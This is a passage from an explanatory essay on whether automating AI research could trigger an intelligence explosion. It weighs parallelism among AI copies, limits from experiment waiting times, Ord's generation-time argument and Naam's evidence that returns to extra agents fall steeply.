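The argument also weakens Trammell's objection as long as AI systems can keep getting faster, because his ceiling limits how many researchers can work at once. But a company may not be able to trade copies for speed freely. The same chips usually process less text in total when they run each copy faster, and the time needed to produce each word limits how fast each copy can run.

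Thinking faster doesn't shorten the ten days of waiting either. For an AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person, a 12-hour training run is like a 15-day wait. The waits are longer in other sciences. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman lists ethical approval for work on people and animals, biosafety approval, and agreements to share data or materials, all of which can take many months. He also lists hiring, visas and peer review. These delays mostly come from rules and institutions, which people could change, unlike the time cells take to grow. Research on AI software involves few delays of either kind.

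*Agent level parallelism 2*, a post on LessWrong, argues that waiting for experiments would slow down a fast-thinking researcher less than one might expect. Many experiments are short, and the researcher can refine a theory or plan the next test while they run. If the experiment runs on a computer, the researcher could be paused to free up chips for it. But this doesn't help when the next decision depends entirely on the result, so a chain of 100 one-day experiments would still take 100 days.

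Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches a related limit without assuming anything about duplication. He defines the generation time as the time AI takes to produce a better AI. In an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of their own chips in two years, then again in one year, then in six months, and so on. In this model, their speed becomes infinite after four years.

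If designing and making new chips always takes at least a month, there are only six doublings in the first four years, and later ones arrive 12 times a year. That is still a 4,096-fold improvement every year, and progress could accelerate further if each round brought a larger gain than the last. But Ord proves that technology can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. He doubts that it could shrink that far, and concludes that a strong feedback loop normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but has no mathematical singularity.

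Ord's limit is a minimum generation time, which would rule out infinite growth even if doubling the researchers always doubled the improvement in each round. Trammell's limit is a ceiling on how much improvement researchers can make in a round, so it can slow progress long before the rounds reach their minimum length.

### Does a λ estimated from people apply to AI?

Several causes of a low λ among human researchers would weaken or disappear with AI copies. Expanding a human field lowers its average talent, but the millionth copy of an AI system is as able as the first. Davidson made this point in his 2023 reply and added that rising salaries can look like a penalty on parallel work.

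Copies also don't need years of training. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the same context as existing ones, and can share code and experiment logs directly. He expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal when AI takes over from people, but only once. Further increases would again depend on better tools.

People disagree about how much identical weights help. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that copies can understand one another's text and all adopt any improvement that one of them learns. A commenter objected that developers can't simply merge a million models that have each trained on a different task, because training for one task slightly worsens performance on others. The commenter added that people sometimes can't understand code they wrote the night before.

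Copies needn't compete for credit, so they have less reason to hide results or rush to publish. Trammell adds that they presumably won't leave to found rival companies. But AI companies will still compete, and their agents may well duplicate work that a rival has kept secret. The benefit is therefore mostly within companies, and λ should rise less for the industry as a whole.

Cooperation could raise λ above 1. Ord considers a case in which each AI researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, L, because everyone benefits slightly from everyone else. The local λ is then 1 + 1/ln(L), which is 1.14 for a thousand researchers and 1.07 for a million. He adds that duplication or harder problems could easily cancel such a small advantage.

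However, copies with the same weights tend to make the same choices, as the three XML workers did. Suppose a field has 100 equally good projects. If people choose independently at random, 20 of them will complete about 18 different projects on average and 40 will complete about 33, which gives a λ of 0.86. If copies of an AI system also choose at random but all consider only the same ten projects, 20 copies will complete 8.8 on average and 40 will complete 9.9, which gives a λ of 0.17. Assigning the copies to different projects would solve this, but only if someone or something can identify the other 90.

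*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If so, forecasters who convert smarter AI into an equivalent number of extra copies would underestimate its value. Above Trammell's ceiling, no such conversion is possible, because extra copies add nothing, while a better idea about what to try is still valuable.

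### Is research already near the ceiling?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam thinks that returns to extra agents are already falling steeply. He accepts that more agents finish many tasks sooner, but argues that they don't help AI solve much harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, performance rises with the logarithm of the number of agents, or more slowly. If, for example, each tenfold increase in agents adds five points to a test score, going from a million agents to a billion adds only 15 points.

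Forecasts assume a much higher λ. Eth and Davidson's simplified model for Forethought uses a λ of 1, and Naam reports that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which implies a λ of 1.38. If λ were 0.1, doubling the rate of progress would take 1,024 times as many agents.

Naam's comparison probably makes the gap look too wide, because test scores flatten as the easy problems run out. In the software-rebuilding experiment by Zhan and colleagues, for example, the exponent based on final scores was much lower than the one based on the time each group took to reach the same score. Naam also cites OpenAI data in which researchers used 124 times as many tokens (units of text a model processes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.1, though the number of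 experiments may have depended more on the available computing power than on how well the agents worked together.

The largest known group of agents was about 10,000, which OpenAI ran for 88 hours, or about 100 years of agent time. They worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI announced a solution. As Naam says, the number of agents doesn't show what the additional ones contributed, and only runs with fewer agents could show whether 1,000 would have needed much longer.

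Evidence from Anthropic suggests otherwise. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that METR examined the company's internal data and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in its progress. If so, Anthropic could still use more AI labour productively. But its models had become more capable as well as more numerous, so we can't tell from the acceleration how much of the gain came from having more of them.
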